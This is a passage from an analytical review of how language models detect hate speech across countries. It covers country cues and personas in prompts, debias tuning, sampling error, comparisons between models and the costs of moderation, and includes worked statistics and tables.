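The best models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2023 at working out where a text came from. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of the recent Reddit comments it was given, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The study did not test whether models can identify regions, but given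 its results, the guesses of Llama 2 and Codellama are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The results also suggest a new problem for region tests. A model that recognises a writer may have learned where that person lives, and could name the right country without using any local clues in the post. Recognition depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen, so using posts by people who have published little online would reduce this risk.

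Designers can also check which clues a model uses by changing them. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with "2026" to see whether dates affected judgements about AI authorship. For three leading models, the replacement changed at most four of the 190 judgements on either of two questions, no more than repeating the original prompt did. A region test could replace "Lagos" with "the city" in the same way. If the model then stops answering "Nigeria", it was relying on the place name rather than on the way Nigerians write.

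### From a post's origin to a local standard

A model can correctly identify where a post comes from and still apply another country's standard to it. The post's origin may not determine the right standard either. For example, someone who grew up in Cairo may post in Egyptian Arabic from Berlin, where German law applies.

The Arabic exam questions provide some evidence that recognising a dialect and using that knowledge are separate abilities. Across the 19 models, the correlation between how well a model named dialects and how well it answered questions in them was 0.43, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). When Altakrori and colleagues named the dialect in the prompt, accuracy fell by about two points on average. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was the best at naming dialects but lost the most accuracy, about ten points. The questions covered subjects such as algebra and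 law, so naming the region could affect hate speech judgements differently.

The labels in CREHate, the set of English posts that Lee and colleagues had people in five countries judge, show how accurate a region guess would have to be to help. Suppose that a model knows every country's labels perfectly but has to guess which of the five countries' standards applies to a post. If its guess is right with probability *g*, and two countries give the same label 78.8% of the time, its accuracy is

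g + (1 − g) × 0.788.

With *g* at 24%, DeepSeek-Coder's rate, accuracy would be 83.9%. With Llama 2's 39%, it would be 87.1%. A model that ignored region and always chose the label most countries gave would reach 87.6%. To match that, a model that knew every local standard perfectly would still have to guess the region correctly about 42% of the time. The required rate would be somewhat lower if the model mostly confused countries with similar labels, such as Australia and the UK.

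### A sounder version of the test

A better test would use untranslated posts from several countries that share a language, with labels from each of those countries for every post. Researchers could then ask a model to judge each post once without its country of origin and once with it, and compare both sets of answers with the local labels. They would use a separate prompt to ask the model which country each post came from, so that its answer did not influence its judgement of the post.

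CREHate's 600 locally collected comments provide much of the material needed for English. Foreigners may have written a few of them, and annotators would still need to mark which of the 600 comments could have come from several places.

Comparing the answers would help to identify a model's weakness. If its judgements matched Singaporean labels better when the prompt named Singapore as the source of a comment, it had probably missed the clues in the text. If it identified Singapore correctly but naming the country in the prompt did not bring its judgements closer to local labels, it more likely had not learned the local standard or did not apply it.

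## Telling the model which country to judge for

If a model does not identify where a post comes from or does not apply the local standard, the user can name the country in the prompt. Platforms often know a user's location, so they can add this country cue with little effort. Three experiments on country cues in hate speech detection produced conflicting results. Lee and colleagues found that the cue hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy. Masud and colleagues found that it brought one model's judgments closer to those of local annotators in all five countries they studied. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026), in *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, found that it made most of their models miss more hate speech.

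### Three different instructions

The three prompts do not ask for the same thing.

| Experiment | Country cue, with Australia as the example | What the country describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | "Answer if this post is hate or not in Australia" | The place whose standard applies |
| Masud and colleagues | "The following statement was made in Australia" | The place where the author wrote the post |
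| Piot and colleagues | "Adopt the identity of someone from Australia" | The person who is judging |

The second prompt doesn't specify which standard to apply, so a model could use the country only to interpret the words. In the third prompt, the model plays one person, whose views may not be typical of the country. The instruction to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity" could also encourage a caricature.

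Researchers studying cultural values have begun to separate these instructions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses three prompts. In the first, the model gives its default judgement. In the second, it gives the norms "widely shared" in a culture, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. In the third, it simulates a single respondent with a given demographic profile. For hate speech, the shared-norms prompt most closely matches a country label, while the single-respondent prompt is better suited to predicting how one annotator would vote.

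### GPT-4 with a country name

Lee and colleagues reran their CREHate prompts, adding the name of each of the five countries in turn, and compared every set of answers with every country's labels. This comparison can separate the effect of naming the right country from the effect of naming any country. The last column below is the average over the four prompts that named a different country.

| Country labels | No cue | Right country named | Another country named |
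|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| United States | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Australia | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Naming the right country never improved accuracy, and for Singapore it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. On average, accuracy was only 0.2 points higher with the right country than with a wrong one. Answers to the prompt that named Singapore matched British labels slightly better than answers to the prompt that named the United Kingdom.

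Naming a country changed between 6.5% and 8% of the answers, but the changes did not follow local opinion. They were also too few for full adaptation. Since each country's answers differed from the original ones on at most 8% of posts, the answers for two countries could differ from each other on at most 16%, while the labels from two countries differ on 16% to 26%.

### FlanT5 and GPT-3.5 with a place of origin

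Masud and colleagues also used CREHate but measured agreement with each country's labels with Cohen's kappa. They lowered the score in proportion to the number of unusable replies. They tested Google's FlanT5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on all the posts, and GPT-3.5 on a sample of 500.

FlanT5-XXL agreed more closely with local annotators in all five countries when the prompt included the country where the statement was made. The effect size was largest for South Africa (1.50), followed by the United States (1.17), and smallest for the United Kingdom (0.71). An effect size expresses a difference relative to its variability, so these figures do not measure how many more posts the model got right.

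With the same cue, GPT-3.5 agreed less with South African and Singaporean annotators than with American, British and Australian ones. This gap between countries does not mean that the cue lowered agreement in South Africa or Singapore. Masud and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and FlanT5 responded differently because only GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback. The models also differ in size and training data, so the experiment cannot test that explanation.

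FlanT5's improvement does not prove that it had learned anything about the five countries. Masud and colleagues report no results for prompts that named the wrong country. In another experiment, the prompt stated before every post that a man had annotated it as hateful. FlanT5's kappa with the dataset's overall majority labels was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the plain prompt. Changing "man" to "woman" also gave 0.42. Each hint was the same for every post, so it could not help the model tell hateful posts from harmless ones. It probably changed how readily the model flagged posts, and a country cue could work in the same way.

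When an English prompt named the language of the posts, GPT-3.5's kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on Arabic posts and from 0.24 to 0.37 on Hindi posts. The language was already evident from the posts themselves, so it is also unclear why this cue helped. It may have helped the model use what it had learned in training, or it may only have made the answers more usable or the threshold for labelling a post as hate speech more suitable.

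### Five open models with a national identity

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now remember personal details, including a user's country. Piot and colleagues wanted to know whether such details would affect hate speech detection. They took posts from MetaHate, a collection of 36 English datasets, keeping only those whose authors' countries were known, and set aside 4,826 for testing.

They then chose twelve countries that rank near the bottom for human rights or LGBTQ+ equality, or whose laws require married women to obey their husbands. They wanted to see whether the models reproduced Western prejudices about these countries, not to predict what people there think. The table compares the models' results with no persona and with national personas.

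| Model | Macro-F1, no persona | Macro-F1, persona | False negative rate, no persona | False negative rate, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.743 | 0.627 | 32% | 71% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.806 | 0.751 | 17% | 31% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.608 | 0.561 | 54% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 8 billion parameters | 0.741 | 0.554 | 42% | 32% |
| Phi 4 mini | 0.664 | 0.596 | 8% | 6% |

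Macro-F1 fell for every model, but for different reasons. Llama, Nemo and Gemma missed more hateful posts. DeepSeek and Phi 4 missed fewer, so their scores must have fallen because they flagged more harmless posts. Macro-F1 alone would not show a platform whether the persona had made its detector too lenient or too strict.

Translating the posts into the persona's language had much less effect on Llama than the persona itself. With translation alone, its macro-F1 was 0.739 and it missed 32% of hateful posts. Adding a persona lowered macro-F1 to 0.599 and raised the miss rate to 71%.

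Llama's miss rate varied with the country, from 62% for Uganda and Nigeria to 80% for Cuba and 92% for North Korea. The North Korean figure is less reliable than the others because the published counts imply that it covers only about 564 hateful posts, compared with about 1,316 without a persona. Piot and colleagues removed unusable replies, so Llama probably gave no clear answer to more than half of the hateful posts when it played a North Korean.

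### Consistency and sensitivity

Piot and colleagues treat the changes that personas cause as bias, whereas Lee and colleagues treat GPT-4's failure to adapt as a limitation, and Masud and colleagues welcome changes that bring a model closer to local annotators. The same change in a model's output can therefore count as a fault in one study and a success in another.

Two measures make the disagreement precise. Consistency is the share of posts that get the same answer with and without the country cue. Gain in agreement is the model's accuracy on a country's labels with the cue, minus its accuracy without it. (Kappa can replace accuracy in this definition.) When there are only two possible answers, every changed answer either corrects a mistake or creates one. If *F* is the share of posts that the cue corrects and *B* is the share that it spoils, then

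consistency = 1 − (F + B)

gain = F − B.

Suppose that two models each match 75 of 100 Singaporean labels without a cue, and that the prompt then names Singapore.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 0 | 12 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 2 | 2 |
| Consistency | 98% | 86% |
| Accuracy with the cue | 73% | 85% |
| Gain | −2 points | +10 points |

Model A ranks first on consistency, but Model B ranks first on gain. A model that corrects 2 mistakes and spoils 12 correct answers out of 100 would have the same 86% consistency as Model B, but lose 10 points of accuracy. Gain can never exceed the share of changed answers, so a perfectly consistent model, whose answers don't change when it is told the country, can't gain anything.

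If the cue changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's answers for Singapore and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, the same formulas imply that it corrected about 3% of the answers and made about 4% wrong. GPT-4 was therefore somewhat sensitive to the country name, but its changes were wrong slightly more often than right.

Piot and colleagues could not measure gain for each country because they used one set of labels for all of them. In one post, the writer expects to hate almost any song sung by a girl. Llama labeled the post hateful when given an American persona but not when given a Saudi one. The second answer could be a stereotype about Saudi Arabia or an accurate prediction of what most Saudis would say, and only labels from Saudi annotators could show which.

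Some of the shared labels are also doubtful. When the researchers later examined 100 posts labelled hateful that their retrained models had missed, they questioned the original label of 74. One of these posts was "I hate racist people very much". Some changes from "hateful" to "not hateful" may therefore have been improvements under any country's standard.

Consistency is a sensible goal when a moderator is applying a company's worldwide rule, because the moderator's nationality should not affect the answer. If a researcher wants to know how Singaporeans would judge a post, gain is the better measure, since the answer should sometimes change with the country.

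CREHate could support a test that uses both measures. The panels from all five countries gave the same label to about 888 of its posts, so changing the country in the prompt should not change a model's answers on those posts. On the other 692, a region-aware model should adapt its answers to the country. Researchers could report consistency on the first group and gain on the second. They should not expect perfect scores on the second, because some of the disagreement between panels is due to chance.

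### The effect of the persona itself

Giving a model a persona can change its answers even when the country adds little. Llama's results with an American persona are a useful check, because several other models already match American judgement best without any cue. With that persona, Llama still had a miss rate of 60%.

That figure appears to cover only posts by Americans, so it is not directly comparable with the 32% for all posts without a persona. But Llama missed 426 hateful posts in the whole test without a persona, and 554 of 927 with the American persona. Even if all 426 earlier misses had been among those 927 posts, the miss rate on them would have been only 46%, so the persona raised it by at least 13.8 points.

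In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for group identities. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,200 machine-generated statements about six groups, telling the model that it was an annotator from either the group the statement was about or a majority group.

| Group in the statement | Misses, no persona | Misses, persona from the group | Misses, persona from outside it |
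|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| Mexicans | 62% | 70% | 73% |
| Muslims | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| Jews | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| LGBTQ people | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Women | 46% | 60% | 69% |

Gemini missed the fewest hateful statements without a persona in all six cases, although according to the paper's text, results without one typically fell between those for the two personas. Assigning any persona affected the miss rate more than the choice between the two did. On average, adding a persona from the targeted group raised the rate by about 10 points, and switching to an outsider raised it by about another 4.

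Assigning a model a personality type, which has nothing to do with nationality, can also change its answers. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* gave four open models personas based on the 16 Myers–Briggs types. When Qwen2.5 judged tweets from another dataset, two personas that differed in only one of the four personality dimensions disagreed on 63% of the tweets. The models' answers also varied with the persona on the 365 CREHate posts labeled hateful in all five countries, where differences between national standards cannot justify the changes.

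Even a profile that gives no real location can affect a model's replies. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 requests that had nothing to do with any place, such as writing a metaphor about time. Without location data, 0.04% of its replies mentioned the place being tested. When a user profile or system instruction gave the location as "Unknown", the rate rose to between 0.5% and 2.9%, or 12 to 72 times as high. Real country names raised it to between 22% and 32%. Some replies in the "Unknown" condition treated the word as the name of a place, so they may reflect confusion about the placeholder more than a tendency to bring up geography.

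The position of the cue also mattered in that study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country in 16.0% of replies when the country was in a profile above the request, but in only 3.8% when it was in the system instruction. The study used open-ended writing tasks, so these rates don't predict how often a hate speech label would change. But the cue's position may affect labels too, so researchers should record where in the prompt they put the country.

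Experiments with country cues therefore need control prompts. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes a suitable one, which tells the model to answer as a human respondent but names no country. If that instruction alone makes a model miss more hate, naming a country is not the cause. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used another control, adding irrelevant information to the prompt. Some of the changes this caused were larger than those caused by demographic details, but only the demographic details changed ratings systematically. A third option is to name the wrong country, as Lee and colleagues did, which needs no new data.

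### Debias tuning

Piot and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the persona through fine-tuning. They call the method debias tuning. The model sees each training post twice, once without a persona and once with one, and both versions have the same correct answer. Let *L₀* be the usual training loss without the persona and *L_c* the loss with it. Each is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer. The combined loss is

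L = (1 + α) × (L₀ + L_c) / 2.

The penalty α is positive if the model is right without the persona but wrong with it, or if either answer is unusable. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% without the persona and 25% with it. The two losses are −ln 0.80 = 0.22 and −ln 0.25 = 1.39, which average 0.80. If α is 0.5, the penalty raises the combined loss to 1.21, so this post has more influence on training.

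The penalty applies only when a persona turns a right answer into a wrong one. But the method uses the same right answers for every country, so it teaches a model to ignore national differences whether or not they are real.

The researchers fine-tuned three of the models with personas from Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. They trained one version of each model on English posts and another on posts translated into those countries' languages. The table shows macro-F1 on the English test posts.

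| Model and prompt | Before tuning | Tuned in English | Tuned in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 0.627 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| Mistral Nemo, no persona | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.791 |
| Mistral Nemo, persona | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
| Phi 4 mini, no persona | 0.664 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Phi 4 mini, persona | 0.596 | 0.599 | 0.596 |

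Tuning helped Llama considerably. The gap between its scores with and without a persona shrank from 0.116 to about 0.05. The other two models hardly improved, and Nemo became worse when tuned on translated posts.

Llama's improvement carried over to some countries that were not in the training data. After tuning in English, its miss rate fell from about 62% to about 25% for Nigeria and Uganda. It was still between 66% and 68% for Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia. The paper gives two different starting rates for each of those three countries, such as 80% and 93% for Cuba, so it is unclear how much Llama improved on them.

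Piot and colleagues also report that tuning removed the significant difference between the British persona and six of the twelve others. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the British results come from only 50 hateful posts and three of the six p-values are below 0.01, the significance threshold the paper uses elsewhere.

The experiment also does not show that the penalty caused Llama's improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on 19,306 posts from the same collection would probably have helped, and Llama improved even without a persona. Training another copy with α set to zero would show how much the penalty adds.

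Researchers could adapt the method to make a model region-aware. They would keep the general label for prompts that name no country and use a country's own label for prompts that name it. The penalty would then apply when the model failed to follow the local label. This would require many more posts with labels from several countries than CREHate contains.

### Gains for some groups and losses for others

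An average gain can hide opposite effects on different groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, intimate or polite texts were, and compared the results with ratings from people of different genders, ages, races and levels of education. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile tended to move the ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness and appeared only in models trained to follow instructions.

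Their measure keeps the disagreement within each group. For ratings on a scale with *K* points, it is

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1).

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution of ratings into the group's, multiplied by how far it would have to move. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. The gain, Δs, is the score with the profile minus the score without it.

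One Reddit comment criticised politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. All four men chose one of two ratings near the middle of the five-point scale. Of the four women, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive". With a male profile, Llama 70B's score for the men rose from 0.76 to 0.91. With a female profile, its score for the women rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all", which was the women's most common answer but did not reflect their disagreement.

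This measure would suit country labels well. With only two possible labels, *s* is 1 minus the difference between the model's probability of "hateful" and the share of annotators who chose that label. Suppose that three of five Singaporeans call a post hateful, and that naming Singapore lowers the model's probability from 90% to 70%. The score rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Accuracy would not change, because the model's answer is "hateful" both times.

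Results like these also depend on how the prompt describes a person. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and found that demographic prompts can improve zero-shot results, but that the wording and the model family strongly influence them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common formats, which combine three ways of assigning a role, such as "You are a" or an interview, with three ways of indicating identity, such as a direct description or a surname. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that such cues are not interchangeable. A study that uses only one wording, like the one by Piot and colleagues, therefore can't establish how national personas affect a model in general.

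### Country names and prompt languages

Writing the prompt in a country's language is another way to signal the country. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier work which found that telling a model to consider a country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of the country's population than prompting it in their language did.

A prompt can also name the society and be written in its local language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey data from 90 societies. Even when the prompt named the society, the models' estimates varied less between societies than the survey answers did. Repeating part of the test in local languages for 16 societies removed between 22% and 69% of this shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but improved accuracy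 only modestly.

The study then combined four societies with four languages to test whether the extra variation was correct. Prompts in other languages sometimes made the models' answers differ more between societies, but did not consistently make them more accurate. The study is about everyday norms, not hate speech, but a hate speech test could have the same problem. A model whose answers differ more between countries may look better adapted without agreeing more with any country's annotators.

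### Background information instead of a country name

Lee and colleagues suggested that giving GPT-4 information about a country's culture might help it more than naming the country. A name helps only if the model has already learned the relevant facts and applies them. For example, one CREHate comment mentions "377A", which a short note could explain to a reader but the words "in Singapore" would not.

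*LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested such notes on Korean comments. Three non-Korean people and three runs of GPT-4o judged the comments with and without generated explanations of their cultural context. With the explanations, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.67 to 0.92, and the people's rose from 0.22 to 0.61. But the test had only 12 comments, and always answering "offensive" would have been right for seven of them. The researchers chose the comments by hand, partly because judging them required cultural knowledge, so the benefit on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

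Gajewska and colleagues built more detailed personas with a system that searched Wikipedia for background information related to a post, then invented an annotator with suitable beliefs and experiences. Gemini's macro-F1 was higher with a persona from the targeted group than with no persona for statements about Black people, Mexicans, LGBTQ people and women, but lower for statements about Muslims and Jews. For statements about Black people, a White persona did better than a Black one (0.857 compared with 0.809), so the benefit may have come from the background information rather than the persona's identity.

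Invented people can also add unwanted assumptions to the prompt. For a post saying that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, the system created a devout Catholic woman from a small town who favoured stricter border controls. The prompt then contained a political opinion on the subject the model had to judge. A factual note about the post would carry less risk of this.

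Cai and Zafarani's Llama 2 results suggest that examples of real judgements may be more useful than descriptions of people. When the model had seen five of an annotator's past labels, adding that person's background reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 60.3%. The researchers gave GPT-5 the annotators' backgrounds but did not test it without them, so their results do not show whether a newer model makes better use of them.

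Researchers could show the model a few posts with a country's labels, taken from outside the test, and compare this with giving it the country's name or a factual note, using the same test posts for all three. Notes mainly supply missing knowledge, while labelled examples also show what local people count as hate speech. If notes helped with a post about 377A but only examples helped with the comment about the attitude of Malays, the model would have needed facts for the first and the local standard for the second.

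## Comparing scores between countries and deciding how to use the model

When a test covers several countries, chance, the prevalence of hate speech, the annotators and the prompt can all create gaps between countries' scores, even if the model handles their posts equally well. The model therefore doesn't necessarily work best in the country where it scores highest.

### Sampling error by country

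Recall depends only on the hateful posts in a test, and a random sample may contain very few. If a test has *n* hateful posts and the detector catches a share *R* of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n).

*HATEDAY* has 31 hateful tweets for Kenya and, by its own count, 430 for India. If measured recall is 50% in both countries, the margin of error is about 18 points either way for Kenya (32% to 68%) and 5 for India. The margin for the difference between the two countries is √(17.6² + 4.7²), or about 18 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

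Reducing the margin takes a lot of labelling where hate is rare:

| Hateful posts | Margin at 50% recall | Random posts to label if 0.2% are hateful | Random posts to label if 1.7% are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 50,000 | 5,900 |
| 400 | 5 points | 200,000 | 23,500 |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 500,000 | 58,800 |

For Kenya, a margin of error of 5 points would take more tweets than the team could trace to the country on the day it sampled. The false positive rate is much easier to measure because nearly all the posts are harmless. With 20,000 tweets and a rate of 5%, its margin of error is only 0.3 points.

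The formula fails when recall is close to 0% or 100%. It would give a margin of zero for a detector that caught all 31 Kenyan tweets, although the true recall could be as low as 89%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in average precision by bootstrapping: they drew many new samples from the labelled tweets, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score each time. Perspective scored 12.3% ± 3.4 for the United States and 9.1% ± 6.1 for Kenya. These intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from this test which country Perspective handled better. The interval for the best Nigerian classifier, 30.9% ± 1.3, looks too narrow, because only about 60 of the tweets were hateful and Perspective's interval on the same tweets was ± 6.5.

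When many countries are compared, some differences will probably appear by chance. Twelve samples form 66 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about three pairs would appear to differ even if the detector were equally good everywhere. These margins of error also don't cover the effect of choosing another day or other annotators.

Comparing two models tested on the same posts requires a different method, based on the posts that only one of them got right. Suppose model A catches six hateful Kenyan tweets that model B misses, and B catches one that A misses. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

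### Scores at different prevalence

Average precision rises with prevalence, so Perspective's scores of 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya do not show that it detects hate speech better in India. A detector that caught half of the hateful posts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones in both countries would have a precision of 46% in India and 9% in Kenya.

Researchers can compare countries more fairly by setting the threshold in each one so that the detector flags the same share of harmless posts, such as 1%, and then comparing recall. They can also calculate the precision the detector would have in each country if hate speech were equally common in all of them. Neither method corrects for differences in the harmless posts, such as a larger share of offensive posts in one country.

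### Limits set by the annotators

A model cannot reliably match labels that are partly a matter of luck, and when hate is rare, a few doubtful labels can lower the best possible score considerably. Suppose a very large panel would call 40 of 20,000 posts hateful. A panel of three misses eight of them and wrongly marks ten others, so it labels 42 posts as hateful. Although its labels are right for 99.9% of posts, a detector that found exactly the 40 hateful posts would score only 76% on recall (32 of 42) and 80% on precision (32 of 40) against those labels.

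Better agreement between annotators may help explain some surprising results. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a competition in which the best F1 was 0.85 for Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, and 0.81 for English. Fleiss' kappa, which measures this agreement, was 0.633 for the Bodo labels and 0.366 for the English ones. The Bodo posts were also easier, so agreement may not be the only reason.

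Researchers can put a model's score in context by scoring people in the same way. In *LLM-C3MOD*, 1,749 Korean annotators matched the majority label 89% of the time on average. This figure overstates human accuracy because each annotator's vote was one of the three that decided the majority. A fairer test would leave one annotator out, then compare both that person and the model with the remaining votes. Scoring unanimously labelled posts separately also reduces noise, but those posts are usually easier.

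### Several prompts and repeated runs

Changing the prompt can affect a model's score as much as changing the country. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel, of which 17% were antisemitic. One prompt gave a definition with examples, while another led the model through five steps, such as checking for sarcasm and quoted statements. The second prompt raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters from 0.57 to 0.66. It also raised the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter version by 0.13 compared with a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

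Adding or removing parts of the definition of hate speech in the prompt can also substantially change models' answers, according to earlier work cited in *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026).

Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so Patel and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times per tweet and took the majority answer. This removes much of the random variation but not the effect of the prompt's wording, so a test needs both repeated runs and several prompts. Repeated runs do not make up for having too few posts. Thirty runs on 31 hateful tweets produce 930 answers, but the sampling error still depends on the number of tweets.

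Unusable answers can also distort comparisons. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave no valid answer in about 15% of cases. For one comparison, Patel and colleagues excluded every tweet for which any model had failed to give a valid answer, which left 8,555 of the 11,315. If a model refuses more posts from one country and researchers drop them, that country's score may cover only its easier posts.

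Researchers should choose the prompts in advance, use the same ones for every country, and report the average and the range. Picking the best prompt for each country after seeing the results would make every score look better than it is.

### Disagreement between models

A country's results also depend heavily on which model researchers test. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million English sentences. They built the sentences from templates that combined 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases, and some of the hateful phrases also called for harm. Each system rated each sentence from 0 to 1 for hatefulness.

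Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for the moderation service of the French company Mistral. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The table shows the average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
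| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Some of these differences are only a matter of scale. Mistral's service appears to flag a sentence when the score exceeds 0.629, and OpenAI's when it exceeds about 0.40, so with a score of 0.5 on each, only OpenAI's would flag it. But the systems also differ in how they treat particular groups. OpenAI's service gave the lowest score of all for "woke people" and the second-highest listed score for Christians, which scale alone can't explain.

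The systems also scored harmless sentences differently. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while scores from OpenAI's service averaged 0.03. For positive sentences containing a slur for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those from OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142.

Fasching and Lelkes found that scores varied less between models for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race than for groups defined by class or education. The choice of model may therefore matter most in countries where hate often targets groups outside the usual lists. However, they tested only English template sentences and gave the models no definition of hate speech. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may agree more.

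Even within one country, a system can work well in one language and fail in another, and a single score for the country would hide the failure. Mustafa and Wu report results from a Singaporean test of harmful content in which WildGuard had an F1 of 79% on Singlish and 2% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese.

### Automatic removal, review or no use

The scores have to support a decision about what happens to a flagged post. Suppose that wrongly removing a harmless post is *c* times as bad as leaving a hateful one online. Automatic removal then does more good than harm only if precision is above

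c / (1 + c).

The minimum precision is 50% if wrongly removing a post is as bad as leaving a hateful one up, and 80% if it is four times as bad. The low end of the margin of error, not just the estimate, should meet this minimum. If 45 of 50 flagged posts in a country's test were hateful, the estimated precision would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be 79%, which is below the 80% minimum.

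| Use in a country | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Automatic removal | Even the low estimate of precision is above the minimum, and false alarms do not fall mainly on one dialect or on people who quote hate to oppose it |
| Flagging for human review | Hateful posts rank well above most harmless ones, and people who understand them have time to read what the model flags |
| No use | The ranking is little better than chance, or the test is too small or its labels too unreliable to tell |

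No detector in *HATEDAY* was accurate enough for general automatic removal, but a platform could automatically remove a small set of top-scoring posts if a separate test showed high precision for them.

### The cost of human review

The share of all posts that moderators must read is

S = recall × prevalence / precision.

Using this formula and the best detector for each sample, Tonneau and colleagues found that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require reading at least 10% of all tweets posted in a day. Ten percent is about 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. Reading 10% would catch 70 to 90% of the hate in most samples but only 40% in Turkish, a language that Perspective does not officially support. Reading 1% would catch 20 to 40% in most places.

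If moderators in India and Kenya each read 10% of their country's tweets and found 80% of the hateful ones, about one in seven tweets they read would be hateful in India, but only one in 63 in Kenya. Kenyan moderators would need to stay attentive through long runs of harmless tweets.

The 2026 audit measured how much hate people see instead of how much they post. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who read tweets in order of a score that combined likely hatefulness with early engagement. At the moderator numbers reported for six languages, this process would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators would have greatly reduced engagement with hateful tweets in German, but a similar result in Arabic would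 have required at least ten times as many.

The team estimated that preventing 80% of this engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while the maximum fine under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act is 10%. For German, it would cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine of €50 million under the German law then in force. The researchers conclude that platforms could afford much more moderation. Their argument is weaker for countries without such fines, and the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue for all eight languages together.

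These estimates rely mostly on Perspective's rankings, so platforms without a good detector of their own will need another way to rank posts after Perspective shuts down.

### Cultural background for moderators from elsewhere

Human review is of limited use if the reviewers do not understand the posts. The Korean comment "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" sounded offensive to moderators from Indonesia and Germany. Koreans did not find it offensive, because it refers to people who helped Japan's colonial government. *LLM-C3MOD* proposes a system that supplies such background in three steps:

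1. GPT-4o picks out phrases that need cultural knowledge, searches the web and writes a factual note, without judging the comment.
2. Three runs of GPT-4o read the comment and the note. If all three agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, three moderators from other countries read the comment in English with the same note, and the majority decides.

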